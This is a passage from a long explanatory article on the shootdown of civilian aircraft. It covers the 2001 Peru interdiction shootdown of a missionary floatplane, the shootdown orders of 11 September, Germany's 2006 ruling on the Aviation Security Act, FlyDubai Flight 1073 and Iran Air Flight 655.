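4. **Visual signals.** The fighter flies ahead of and above the aircraft and rocks its wings, flashes its lights or lowers its landing gear, which tells the pilot to follow or land.
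5. **Warning shots.** These need the permission of the general commanding the air region or, in his absence, his chief of staff.
6. **A senior officer's approval.** The same general or chief of staff must approve again before anyone fires at the aircraft, and must verify that the earlier steps are complete.
7. **Fire.** The fighter first tries to disable the aircraft. If it still does not obey, the general may order its destruction.

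By 2001 the usual surveillance aircraft was a CIA-operated Cessna Citation, a business jet with radar and an infrared camera. A Peruvian liaison officer flew with the American crew and relayed messages between the fighter and the command post at Pucallpa. The Americans found the target, guided the fighter to it and had to report any breach of the procedure to their superiors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes two parallel chains of command, which left the Americans with no authority over the decision to fire.

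### The attack of 20 April 2001

Kevin Donaldson, a missionary pilot, took off from the river near Islandia, on Peru's border with Brazil and Colombia, at about 9:39 a.m. He was flying Jim and Veronica "Roni" Bowers home to Iquitos with their six-year-old son, Cory, and seven-month-old daughter, Charity. The couple had been arranging a Peruvian visa for Charity. Donaldson had telephoned a plan for the round trip to the Iquitos airport office two days earlier, but he did not report his departure that morning, so no flight plan was active. He could use only one of his two radios at a time, and the one in use was set to the long-range band on which he normally spoke to his wife.

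The Citation's radar picked up the floatplane a minute later as it crossed from Brazil. According to the U.S. State Department's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), the account of a joint American and Peruvian inquiry, the American pilot decided at 9:57 not to move close enough to read the floatplane's registration, because a trafficker who noticed the Citation could escape over the border. The Peruvian officer in charge at Pucallpa found no flight plan. At about 10:00, personnel at the air force base in Iquitos thought of Donaldson's aircraft, OB-1408, and asked the airport tower where it was. The tower replied that it was at Islandia, but nobody passed this on to Pucallpa.

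The American pilot described the contact to the liaison officer as a single-engined floatplane, but the liaison officer, going by the image on his console, reported it as twin-engined. A Peruvian A-37, a light attack jet, took off from Iquitos at 10:10.

The table covers the last 13 minutes, in local time. It mainly follows the Inspector General's chronology, which was taken from the Citation's videotape. The other inquiries give times for some events that differ by up to two minutes.

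| Time | Peruvian crews and commanders | American crew | Floatplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:35 | A-37 crew sights the floatplane | | Radio still on the long-range band |
| 10:36 to 10:37 | Liaison officer calls on three frequencies | | Hears nothing |
| 10:38 | A-37 crew reads out the registration, OB-1408 | Misses it amid other radio traffic | |
| 10:39 | Liaison officer orders warning shots; 14 seconds later the A-37 reports no response, and 8 seconds after that asks to attack | Pilot says the aircraft does not fit a trafficker's profile | Flies steadily on |
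| 10:40 | Liaison officer requests approval to attack | Pilot advises the American officer at Pucallpa against it | |
| 10:41 | The general, in Lima, approves by telephone | | |
| 10:42 to 10:43 | A-37 crew calls three more times | Pilot asks whether the A-37 can fly in front and identify the aircraft | |
| 10:44 | Liaison officer passes on the registration and obtains approval again | Pilot asks if he is sure of the target; he says yes | Jim Bowers notices the fighter at about this time |
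| 10:45 | A-37 fires and misses | Pilot and co-pilot agree that the attack is a mistake | Donaldson calls the Iquitos tower |
| 10:46 | A-37 reports that it is firing | Hears Donaldson talking to the tower | Donaldson reports military aircraft nearby and says he does not know what they want |
| 10:47 | Liaison officer answers "wait a minute" | Pilot tries to explain that the floatplane is talking to the tower | Donaldson gives his route |
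| 10:48 | A-37 fires again and hits; liaison officer orders it to stop | Calls for a halt in English and Spanish | Donaldson shouts, "They're killing us!" |

The bullets killed Roni and Charity Bowers and shattered bones in Donaldson's leg. He landed the burning floatplane on the Amazon, where local people rescued him, Jim and Cory.

The liaison officer's first three calls could not reach Donaldson because his short-range radio was off. One of the three frequencies, 126.9 megahertz, was also useless because Peru's civil aviation authorities had retired it about four years earlier, though it was still in the programme's instructions. The A-37 crew used it for the later calls. According to the Senate committee, the crew switched from the Iquitos tower's frequency to the retired one at almost exactly the moment Donaldson switched to the tower's.

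The joint inquiry accepted that the A-37 had fired at least two bursts of warning shots, but the Inspector General found no indication of any. Even in the joint inquiry's account, Donaldson had little chance of seeing them. His aircraft was flying at 115 knots, and the A-37 had to stay above 130 to remain under control. The jet fired from behind with its nose up, so the bullets climbed away.

The fighter got close enough to identify the aircraft, and its crew had the registration, OB-1408, ten minutes before the fatal shots. The liaison officer was carrying a list that showed OB-1408 as a floatplane belonging to a Baptist mission in Iquitos, but he never looked it up. The general gave his first approval before the number had been sent to Pucallpa. More than one witness told the joint inquiry that when the liaison officer passed the number on, nobody at the command post heard it.

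Language explains part of this failure. The American crews had taken a two-week Spanish course and relied on the liaison officer's English, and he answered several of the pilot's warnings only with "What?" or not at all. But he also told investigators he had been convinced throughout that the aircraft was a trafficker's. On the tape in ABC News' *'Justice Denied' in CIA Shootdown of Missionaries* (2010), the pilot asks him, "Are you sure is bandito?", a question he understood and answered with a yes.

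### What the Inspector General found

The CIA first presented the attack as an exception in a well-run programme. Its Inspector General, John Helgerson, then examined all 15 shootdowns. His investigators conducted more than 200 interviews, watched videotapes of 14 of the attacks, and found violations in every one.

| Failure | Shootdowns, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No adequate identification of the aircraft as a suspected trafficker | 9 |
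| No visual signals | 15 |
| No warning shots | 9 |
| Breakdown in the Peruvian chain of command | 14 |
| Too little time for the steps and for the target to respond | 10 |

In six of the earlier cases, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and the authorisation to fire. The Inspector General also found that in many cases the Peruvians shot an aircraft down within two to three minutes of the fighter sighting it. The interception of the missionaries' aircraft was slower than many of the others.

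Investigators in the joint inquiry knew of no innocent deaths before 2001. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because in eight of the 14 earlier cases the crews attacked without adequately identifying the aircraft. They may have been right each time because traffickers were flying most of the aircraft they intercepted.

### How the checks wore away

The Inspector General had tapes of the early shootdowns, which show that some safety steps were missing from the start, whereas the Senate committee described procedures that eroded over the years. In the first attack, on 16 May 1995, an American pilot said "shoot him down" and the liaison officer repeated it to the fighter, although no Peruvian commander on the ground had given approval. CIA officers reported a "by-the-book" effort, and the agency told Congress the same.

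The written rules gradually changed to match the practice. An American pilot told the Inspector General that the Peruvians considered visual signals too dangerous and that the requirement to use them disappeared from the operating instructions in late 1996. The 1997 and 1999 instructions do not list visual signals as a step. The 1999 instructions are also inconsistent about warning shots. On one page, only the general may authorise the use of weapons, but on the next, the liaison officer may authorise warning shots.

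Training made the omissions routine, because crews never rehearsed using visual signals, encountering an innocent aircraft or handling a disagreement on board. They practised bringing the fighter and the Citation together safely, especially after two aircraft touched in flight in 1999. In every exercise the target failed to answer the radio, and the fighter went on to simulated warning shots and a simulated attack. The American pilot of 20 April had taken part in 80 to 100 tracking operations, and that day's was the first to go beyond radio calls.

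Reporting violations could have stopped them, but several CIA officers believed it might end the programme. Officers reported only one improper shootdown, on 17 August 1997, and a team from headquarters then called it the sole deviation in the programme's history. Less than two weeks before that shootdown, a fighter had shot down an aircraft 90 seconds after the first attempt at radio contact, and officers had reported full compliance. In July 2000, officers reported that crews had completed the radio calls, visual signals and warning shots in two minutes, and headquarters sent congratulations.

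In 1995 traffickers mostly flew at night in a recognisable pattern, and law enforcement tips led to most interceptions. By 1998 tips had almost stopped, and crews had begun following chance contacts in daylight. An intercepted plane with no flight plan was now much less likely to be trafficking drugs. As an invented example, suppose traffickers never file a plan and the command post cannot find one for a quarter of innocent flights. A missing plan then multiplies the odds of trafficking by four. If a tip had already made the odds 9 to 1, they rise to 36 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. For a chance contact at 1 to 9, they rise only to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. The crews continued to treat both kinds of contact as traffickers unless something proved otherwise.

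Participants also defined evasion very loosely. They variously told the Inspector General that an aircraft was evading if it turned, climbed, descended, sped up, slowed down or kept straight on. Officers had claimed evasion in eight of the 15 cases. Investigators who watched the tapes found it clear in three, and in a fourth the target flew erratically after the fighter had fired on it. Donaldson was following the bends of the river so that he could land his floatplane on it in an emergency. The Peruvian crew took his turns, his speed and the rain ahead of him as signs that he was fleeing. When he turned north at 10:46, even the American pilot, who had doubts, said the plane was probably illegal.

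### An observer who could not stop the attack

At 10:40 the American pilot told the American officer at Pucallpa, "I understand this is not our call," and recommended following the aircraft instead of attacking it. The officer told Senate staff that he had passed this on through an interpreter. He and his Peruvian counterpart gave the joint inquiry conflicting accounts, and the person named as interpreter did not remember the conversation.

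The pilot's alternative was good because the floatplane was heading further into Peru, towards an airport where police could have inspected it. Even if it had been carrying drugs, letting it fly on for a while would have endangered nobody, so there was little reason to risk killing innocent people.

If he had had the power to stop the attack, he would probably have saved the passengers. When the Americans called for a halt at 10:48, the liaison officer relayed the call and the fighter crew acknowledged it within seconds. But a veto would have added less protection in some earlier cases, because Americans had improperly interfered in at least five of the earlier cases, usually by urging the Peruvians to go faster. In one, they encouraged the Peruvians to fire at an aircraft that was already down.

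### The defence of the programme

Of the 15 shootdowns, 11 happened by day and one in the early evening, but CIA participants argued that most had taken place at night, when visual signals were impossible. They also said the signals endangered the fighter and gave traffickers time to escape. The danger was real, since the A-37 could not fly slowly enough to stay beside many light aircraft. One officer who helped write the procedures said that a pilot who could not signal had to break off, but aircrew told investigators they had never heard of this rule.

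Another argument was that the fighter pilot needed discretion, and that good intelligence could make a step in the procedure unnecessary. One officer wrote that in the July 2000 case, other evidence had made the registration number unimportant. That may have been true, but there was no such intelligence about the missionaries.

In a 2010 statement to ABC News, the CIA said that Peru had run the programme, that CIA personnel could neither direct nor prohibit Peruvian actions, and that they had protested against the identification of the floatplane. This is a fair account of what the crew did that morning, but it omits that the agency had for six years neglected its duty to report violations.

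Supporters could also cite the fall in Peru's coca cultivation, from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,200 in 2000. Over the same period, cultivation fell by more than two-thirds in Bolivia, which had no interception programme, and more than doubled in Colombia, which had one. The Senate committee accepted that the programme's flights over Peru had helped but could not judge their effect on the region as a whole.

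### Compensation and later safeguards

In March 2002 the United States agreed to pay $8 million. The Alabama Baptist's *Peru missionary family nears settlement* lists Jim Bowers among the recipients and says the payment also settled Donaldson's claims. The US government admitted no liability, and Peru agreed to replace the floatplane, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Missionary who lost family in plane tragedy rebuilds his life*. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Air Interdiction Program* (2002) expressed both governments' regret and cleared Donaldson of responsibility. The Inspector General later found that the US government had relied on the CIA's false assurance that the earlier interceptions had followed the rules when it agreed to settle.

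The Justice Department declined to prosecute CIA officers in 2005. The CIA gave 16 current and retired officers administrative punishments, according to Salon's *CIA releases report on 2001 plane shootdown over Peru* (2010). One of them told ABC News that his punishment was a letter of reprimand that would be removed from his file after a year.

The United States suspended its support for interceptions in Peru and Colombia after the attack. The Senate committee recommended putting fluent Spanish speakers in the American crews, using a dedicated radio frequency, training for cases of doubt, and having the general or his chief of staff at the command post. It also asked both governments to consider giving American officials the power to stop an interception.

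The programme resumed in Colombia in August 2003 with additional safeguards, according to *Drug Control* (2005), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. One safeguard, described in a 2004 American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, was that one of the programme's surveillance aircraft had to be present before an interception could begin. Previously, any Colombian air force aircraft could intercept a suspect anywhere in the country's airspace.

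## Hijacked airliners and the order to shoot, 2001 to 2026

The Soviet officers who ordered the attack on Flight 007 took it for a spy plane. In a hijacking, officials may know that the aircraft is an airliner, which airline it belongs to and how many people it carries, but they do not know whether someone aboard is about to crash it into a target on the ground. Even if they did, they would still have to decide whether a government may kill the passengers to prevent it.

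### The authorisation of 11 September 2001

Before 2001, American officers understood that an order to shoot down an airliner had to come from the President or the Secretary of Defense, according to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. Planners of air defence exercises assumed that a hijacked aircraft would approach from abroad, leaving time to identify it and send up fighters. On 11 September 2001, all four hijacked aircraft took off inside the United States, and air defence controllers had at most nine minutes' warning of any of them. According to the Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had only seven alert sites left in the country, with two fighters each. Its Northeast sector, which had to deal with all four hijackings, could call on two of those sites.

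By 9:37 hijackers had crashed three of the aircraft. Vice President Dick Cheney reached the shelter conference room at the White House shortly before 10:00. He and President George W. Bush both told the Commission that Bush approved shooting down hijacked aircraft in a call soon after Cheney arrived. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, remembered hearing Cheney's side of such a call, but the Commission found no document recording it, and two people taking notes near Cheney did not mention it. The Vice President is not in the military chain of command, so if Bush did not give his approval in that call, Cheney had no authority when he first told officers to engage.

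| Time | White House and Pentagon | Northeast sector | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 to 10:03 | Secret Service reports an aircraft heading for Washington | | United Airlines Flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | | Learns of the hijacking of United 93 | |
| 10:10 | | Tells the fighters over Washington that they may not shoot | |
| 10:10 to 10:18 | Cheney twice authorises an attack, on an aircraft reported 80 and then 60 miles away | | |
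| 10:14 to 10:19 | White House officer relays the authorisation to the Pentagon | | |
| 10:18 to 10:20 | Bush confirms it by telephone | | |
| About 10:30 | Cheney authorises an attack on an aircraft 5 to 10 miles away | | The aircraft is a medical helicopter |
| 10:31 | | Receives the authorisation | |
| 10:42 | | | Fighters from Andrews Air Force Base take off with permission to fire |

Each aircraft that Cheney cleared the fighters to attack had already crashed or was harmless. The one reported 80 and then 60 miles out was United 93, which had crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers. Civil controllers may have been watching a display of its projected path instead of its radar echo, and the Secret Service passed on their reports.

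The order also changed as it passed down the chain of command. The White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they could verify that it had been hijacked. The message that reached the Northeast sector at 10:31 allowed fighters to shoot down aircraft that did not respond. That wording would have covered an airliner that had a broken radio but had not been hijacked.

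The sector never passed the message to the fighters from Langley, Virginia, circling over Washington. Its commander told the Commission that he did not know the order's ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings* reports that military officials also argued that the pilots had no specific targets yet and could not simply receive permission to shoot down any commercial aircraft. The Langley pilots' only orders were to "ID type and tail", meaning to report an aircraft's type and tail number. Their lead pilot had heard nothing about hijackings, and when he saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian cruise missile. At 10:39, Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the fighters had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

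The pilots from Andrews, just outside Washington, had different instructions. General David Wherley of the District of Columbia Air National Guard received his orders from a Secret Service agent with a telephone at each ear, who was relaying what a colleague at the White House said were Cheney's words. Wherley translated them as "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. One of his pilots, Heather Penney, explains in an oral history on Bunk that their chain of command did not include NORAD. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew that morning that these fighters were airborne under different rules. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004) suggests that the Secret Service and the base had probably arranged this beforehand, but that is a guess, and the improvised telephone relay counts against it.

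NORAD officers maintained that they would have stopped United 93. The Commission doubted this because it estimated that the aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, before the sector had any authority to fire. The delay could have cost many lives if the passengers had not acted, but it may also have saved the crew of the helicopter.

### The German ruling of 2006

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed, but the German parliament responded by passing an Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it against human lives and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in,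 could give the order. A group of regular air travellers, including lawyers and an airline captain, challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006.

The court's main argument was about human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable. Passengers and crew on a hijacked aircraft are already at the hijackers' mercy. The court reasoned that if the state kills them to save others, it treats them as objects and denies them the value that every person has for his or her own sake. This applied even if they had only minutes to live, because the constitution protects a life however short it is likely to be. The court saw no such objection to shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers aboard, since they would be bearing the consequences of their own choice and could end the danger by surrendering. It still found the whole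 provision void, because it then read the constitution as barring the armed forces from using military weapons to help the police in a disaster.

The court also doubted that anyone could know enough about what was happening aboard in time to decide whether to shoot. Unions of pilots and cabin crew had told it that a fighter pilot looking into a cockpit can tell little about what those inside intend, and that the situation aboard can change within moments. Information from the cabin has to pass through the cockpit and air traffic control before it reaches a minister, so the minister would usually be acting on suspicion.

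The case for the law begins with the people on the ground, whom the state also has a duty to protect. If the hijackers will kill the passengers anyway, shooting the aircraft down takes only minutes from them and may save thousands of others. The firing threshold *W* / (*W* + *M*) applies here too, with harm counted in deaths: *W* is the *N* people aboard, and *M* is the *G* people who would die on the ground. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft really will hit its target, shooting saves lives on average when

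*p* > *N* / (*N* + *G*).

For 180 people aboard and 1,000 on the ground, the threshold is 15 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if only 20 people on the ground are at risk, for example because the police have cleared a building. The formula leaves out deaths from falling wreckage, and *p* has to allow for the chance that people aboard regain control.

Supporters of such laws have also suggested that anyone who boards an aircraft implicitly accepts the risk of being shot down. The court dismissed this as an unrealistic fiction. It also held that the state may fulfil its duty to protect people on the ground only by means that the constitution allows.

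Better cameras and faster communications could resolve the court's doubts about information, but they would not affect its argument from dignity. A critic can reply that the people in the target building have dignity too. The court's answer depends on distinguishing killing people from failing to save them, and someone who thinks a government is equally responsible for both will not accept it.

The court left open whether an official who ordered a shootdown despite the ruling would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung said he would give the order if there were no other way to protect the public, and a fighter crews' association advised pilots to refuse. The court later accepted that the armed forces may use military weapons in an exceptional catastrophe, but in 2013 it ruled that the full cabinet, not the defence minister alone, must decide to deploy them, even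 in an emergency.

### FlyDubai Flight 1073

On 30 September 2026, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 left Dubai for Tel Aviv at 03:05 GMT with 182 people aboard. It was at 34,000 feet (10,400 metres) until 05:21, according to tracking data the Associated Press compiled for a timeline in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Inside FlyDubai's 4-hour ordeal*. It then dived to 16,600 feet, climbed, and dived again to 15,000. In the steepest part, it lost more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds, according to Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026).

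The co-pilot had attacked the captain, Smit Machchhar. Machchhar and Israeli and Saudi officials agree on this, and a forensic report found head injuries consistent with the cockpit's emergency axe, according to Pavithran's *flydubai incident* (2026). Accounts differ on how help got into the cockpit. Machchhar recalls blocking blows while he reached for the knob that opens the door, according to Al-Monitor's *Captain of flydubai plane describes blocking axe blows as co-pilot attacked* (2026). The Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates says a pilot travelling to fly the return leg noticed the door moving strangely and entered with the access code. Crew and passengers overpowered the co-pilot, and two off-duty pilots landed the aircraft at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

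Emirati prosecutors allege that the co-pilot planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. They cite a detailed confession, but their investigation is still open.

*From secret orders to fighter jets* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Israel sent up two fighters under a standing order for suspected hijackings. The air force stressed the same day that activating the order does not necessarily mean there is a security incident.

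Only unnamed Israeli sources have described what Israel would have done next. In CBS News' *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain* (2026), they say it was ready to fire. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel was prepared to shoot down flydubai flight amid attempted hijacking* gives more of their account to CBS News. The air force had called the cockpit and received no answer. If the airliner had come within a set distance of Israel, fighters would have entered Jordanian airspace, flown as close as possible, and looked into the cockpit and then the cabin for signs of panic. A committee would have weighed their reports. If the committee had concluded that hijackers were in control, and the hijackers had stayed silent and made no demands, the defence minister and the prime minister would have made the final decision. According to The Hitavada's *Israel was ready to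 shoot down flydubai jet* (2026), the sources were confident that fighters could have intercepted the aircraft before it reached Tel Aviv.

Some details conflict. The sources said Israel recalled its fighters once the airliner, about 400 miles away, had turned towards Saudi Arabia. But the tracking data show it turning back after briefly entering Jordan, and no part of Jordan is more than about 220 miles from Israel. An Israeli official told Reuters that the transponder was off for nearly half an hour, which is hard to reconcile with the distress codes in the Associated Press timeline.

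Those codes also show that a correct signal can mislead. The aircraft sent the general emergency code at 05:28, then switched at 05:35 to 7500, the code for unlawful interference, and transmitted that for nearly an hour. Reuters reports, from the captain's account, that he opened the door during one of the dives and that passengers then overpowered the co-pilot. The last dive on record ended at about 05:24. If the struggle was over soon after that, the aircraft was transmitting a hijack code while people who wanted to land it safely were at the controls. At 05:42 it turned west into Jordan, and for four minutes it flew towards Israel, still transmitting the code. A fighter pilot looking into the cockpit then might have seen a wounded captain and strangers in the pilots' seats, much as after a successful hijacking.

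A shootdown in those minutes would have killed 182 people, 166 of them Israeli passengers, even though the people on board had probably already stopped the attack. None of the published accounts suggests that Israel was about to fire. The sources say its fighters had not yet inspected the aircraft and the ministers did not yet have a decision to make.

### Why political leaders keep the decision

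A pilot or a sector commander can judge whether an aircraft is on course for a city, but governments want someone who answers to voters to choose between the people aboard and the people below. A wrong decision could also breach Article 3 bis and make the state responsible for killing many of another country's citizens. Political leaders can also telephone other governments and draw on intelligence that pilots never see.

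Most of the alarms are false, too. Israel's directive, which the military calls "World Trade", also covers technical faults and medical emergencies (Ben Kimon, 2026, *The IDF order activated during the flydubai hijack attempt*). Fighters once escorted an airliner from London after a passenger had apparently renamed a Wi-Fi hotspot with the Arabic word for "terrorist" (Jewish News, *Israel Air Force escorts London flight into Ben Gurion*). A more dangerous false alarm came in April 2007, when a Continental Airlines Boeing 777 from Newark approached Israel without answering controllers. Israel sent up four fighters, and Israeli television reported that the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff had been warned that the air force was about to shoot (AFP, 2007). The fighters forced the airliner to change course, its pilot renewed contact, and all 273 passengers landed safely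 (Israel National News).

Referring the decision to national leaders takes minutes. On 11 September, Cheney's first authorisation took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the Northeast sector, long enough for an airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour to cover 210 to 280 kilometres. Even if the order were relayed without delay, there would be little time to act in a small country, or when hijackers seize an aircraft just after take-off from a nearby airport.

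Israel tries to gain time by identifying airliners before they arrive. Pilots bound for the country must identify themselves with an agreed code at two points, the outer one far enough away for fighters to take off and check the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli aviation security procedures prompted by flydubai attempted hijacking*. Captains may ask passengers to open their window shades so that fighter pilots can see inside. Officials rehearse the sequence down to the minute.

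Within weeks of the attacks, the Pentagon delegated the decision to two Air Force generals, who could order a shootdown as a last resort if there was no time to reach the President or the Secretary of Defense. This avoids the delay of finding a politician, but a general with two minutes to decide may know no more about who is flying the aircraft than Cheney did about the helicopter.

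## Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Wrong information about an aircraft can also mislead the people who operate the weapons. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with missiles. The ship's computer had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported what it showed. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries on the ground shot down a British and an American jet after the batteries' computers misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted the result.

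### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 the US Navy was protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. American commanders had since received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be fired on.

On the morning of 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, whose computers recorded the whole flight.

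The table follows the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Times are Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

| Time | Recorded track of the airliner | Aboard Vincennes | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Takes off 47 miles away | Operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" | |
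| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | | The frigate USS Sides picks it up on radar |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First warning, on the military distress frequency | |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Operator reports a military code and a possible F-14; first warning on the civil distress frequency | |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Captain says he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner | Task force commander agrees, but wants it warned first; crew members on Sides judge it an airliner |
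| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire | |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | Crew members report that it is descending; captain decides to fire | Captain of Sides judges it no threat |
| 10:24 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch | Fires two missiles | Airliner's pilot makes a routine position report |

The first missile hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died.

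The captain, William Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the contact, and for much of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre, where Rogers and his team worked.

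The airliner's pilots probably never heard the warnings. Five of the nine went out on the military frequency, and the investigators thought the pilots were too busy with take-off and two civil control centres to monitor the frequency used for the other four. The warnings were also ambiguous, because they described the aircraft by its course and speed instead of its transponder code. Obeying such a call could be dangerous. Four weeks earlier, a British Airways airliner had followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

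### A code from another aircraft

An airliner's transponder sends its assigned code in Mode III. Military aircraft can also reply in Mode II, and the crew of the Vincennes had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used Mode II with the code 1100. Aegis recorded only one code from Flight 655, the civil code 6760 that the control tower had assigned.

The ship's identification supervisor also had a separate readout that showed transponder replies only from within a range of distances, which the operator had to set by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his display followed the aircraft, but the readout still covered the area around the airport. Layers of air near the sea surface were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply that he saw.

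A crew member announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, where the label looked as reliable as the other information displayed. The label was based on a brief reading that the ship's main computer never associated with the airliner.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his review that this error was not critical, because without the label the contact would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe added that an attacker could send a civil code or fly along an airway as a disguise. This is true, but it means that almost nothing the airliner's crew normally did could have protected the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports Crowe as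 saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft "had not come to participate in the ongoing surface action", a standard that required proof that the airliner was harmless.

### How a climbing aircraft came to be reported as descending

The crew were expecting an attack, which predisposed them to see one. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a sea battle on 18 April. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was well placed to guide an attacker.

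In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Ships challenged only the contacts that already worried them, so these counts did not reflect the amount of civilian traffic. More than a thousand airline flights a week crossed the region, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown. A crew could still easily conclude from the challenges that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military.

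From about 15 miles out, the petty officer who coordinated information about air contacts reported that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and was shouting by the end. His console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the same figures, but he passed the report on without doing so. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men reporting to him.

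A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer's mind had altered the data to fit an attack he was already convinced of, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". Several crew members also later recalled, wrongly, that the aircraft was at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to the recording, it passed that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

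Expectation may not fully explain the error. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have swapped distance and altitude, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. The crew may also have mixed up track numbers. Vincennes at first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. At 10:22 an operator called up track 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed never exceeded about 385 knots before the missile hit. The similarity to 448 may be a coincidence. The investigators ruled out two aircraft having shared the number on the data link, but someone still using the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's figures.

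The displays made errors harder to notice. The large screens could not show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to read its altitude from a small display and compare it with an earlier reading. For *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) interviewed Matt Jaffe, who had worked on Aegis in the 1970s at its manufacturer, RCA. Jaffe had pushed for an indicator that showed the direction. His managers replied that the screen had little room, that more information could overload operators, and that the radar's beam could distort the calculation. Ding sides with later studies that blame overload and awkward displays more than collective bias. The two explanations are compatible, because people are more likely to rely on an expectation when checking it takes effort.

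It is also uncertain whether the reports of a descent changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

### The other ship's judgement

USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, had no Aegis system. Its crew tracked the airliner on the ship's own radar and saw that it was climbing and transmitting a civil transponder code. Two men recalled thinking it was a "Haj flight", their name for a regular Iranian airline service, and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. The officer did not remember hearing this.

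The captain of Sides considered the aircraft harmless because it would pass well clear of his ship, it was not using a fighter's radar, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had caused no trouble. He then turned his attention to the Iranian patrol aircraft. An observer aboard Sides recalled people shouting about a commercial airliner. Vincennes had taken tactical control of Sides a few minutes earlier, but the published timeline records no message telling Rogers that Sides had reached a different conclusion.

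The crew of Sides had an easier task because they were not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not coming straight at them. They also gave their accounts after learning what the aircraft was, so they may have remembered being more certain than they were. Still, they had used a different radar and had not taken part in the conversation aboard Vincennes, so their judgement was the best independent check available.

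Aboard Vincennes, the officer who thought the aircraft might be an airliner jumped up and said so to Rogers, who raised a hand to acknowledge him but continued the engagement. The Navy found a similar weakness after the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit another, though nobody was seriously hurt. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the practice of pressing an objection until someone deals with it.

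### Objections to the official account, and the settlement with Iran

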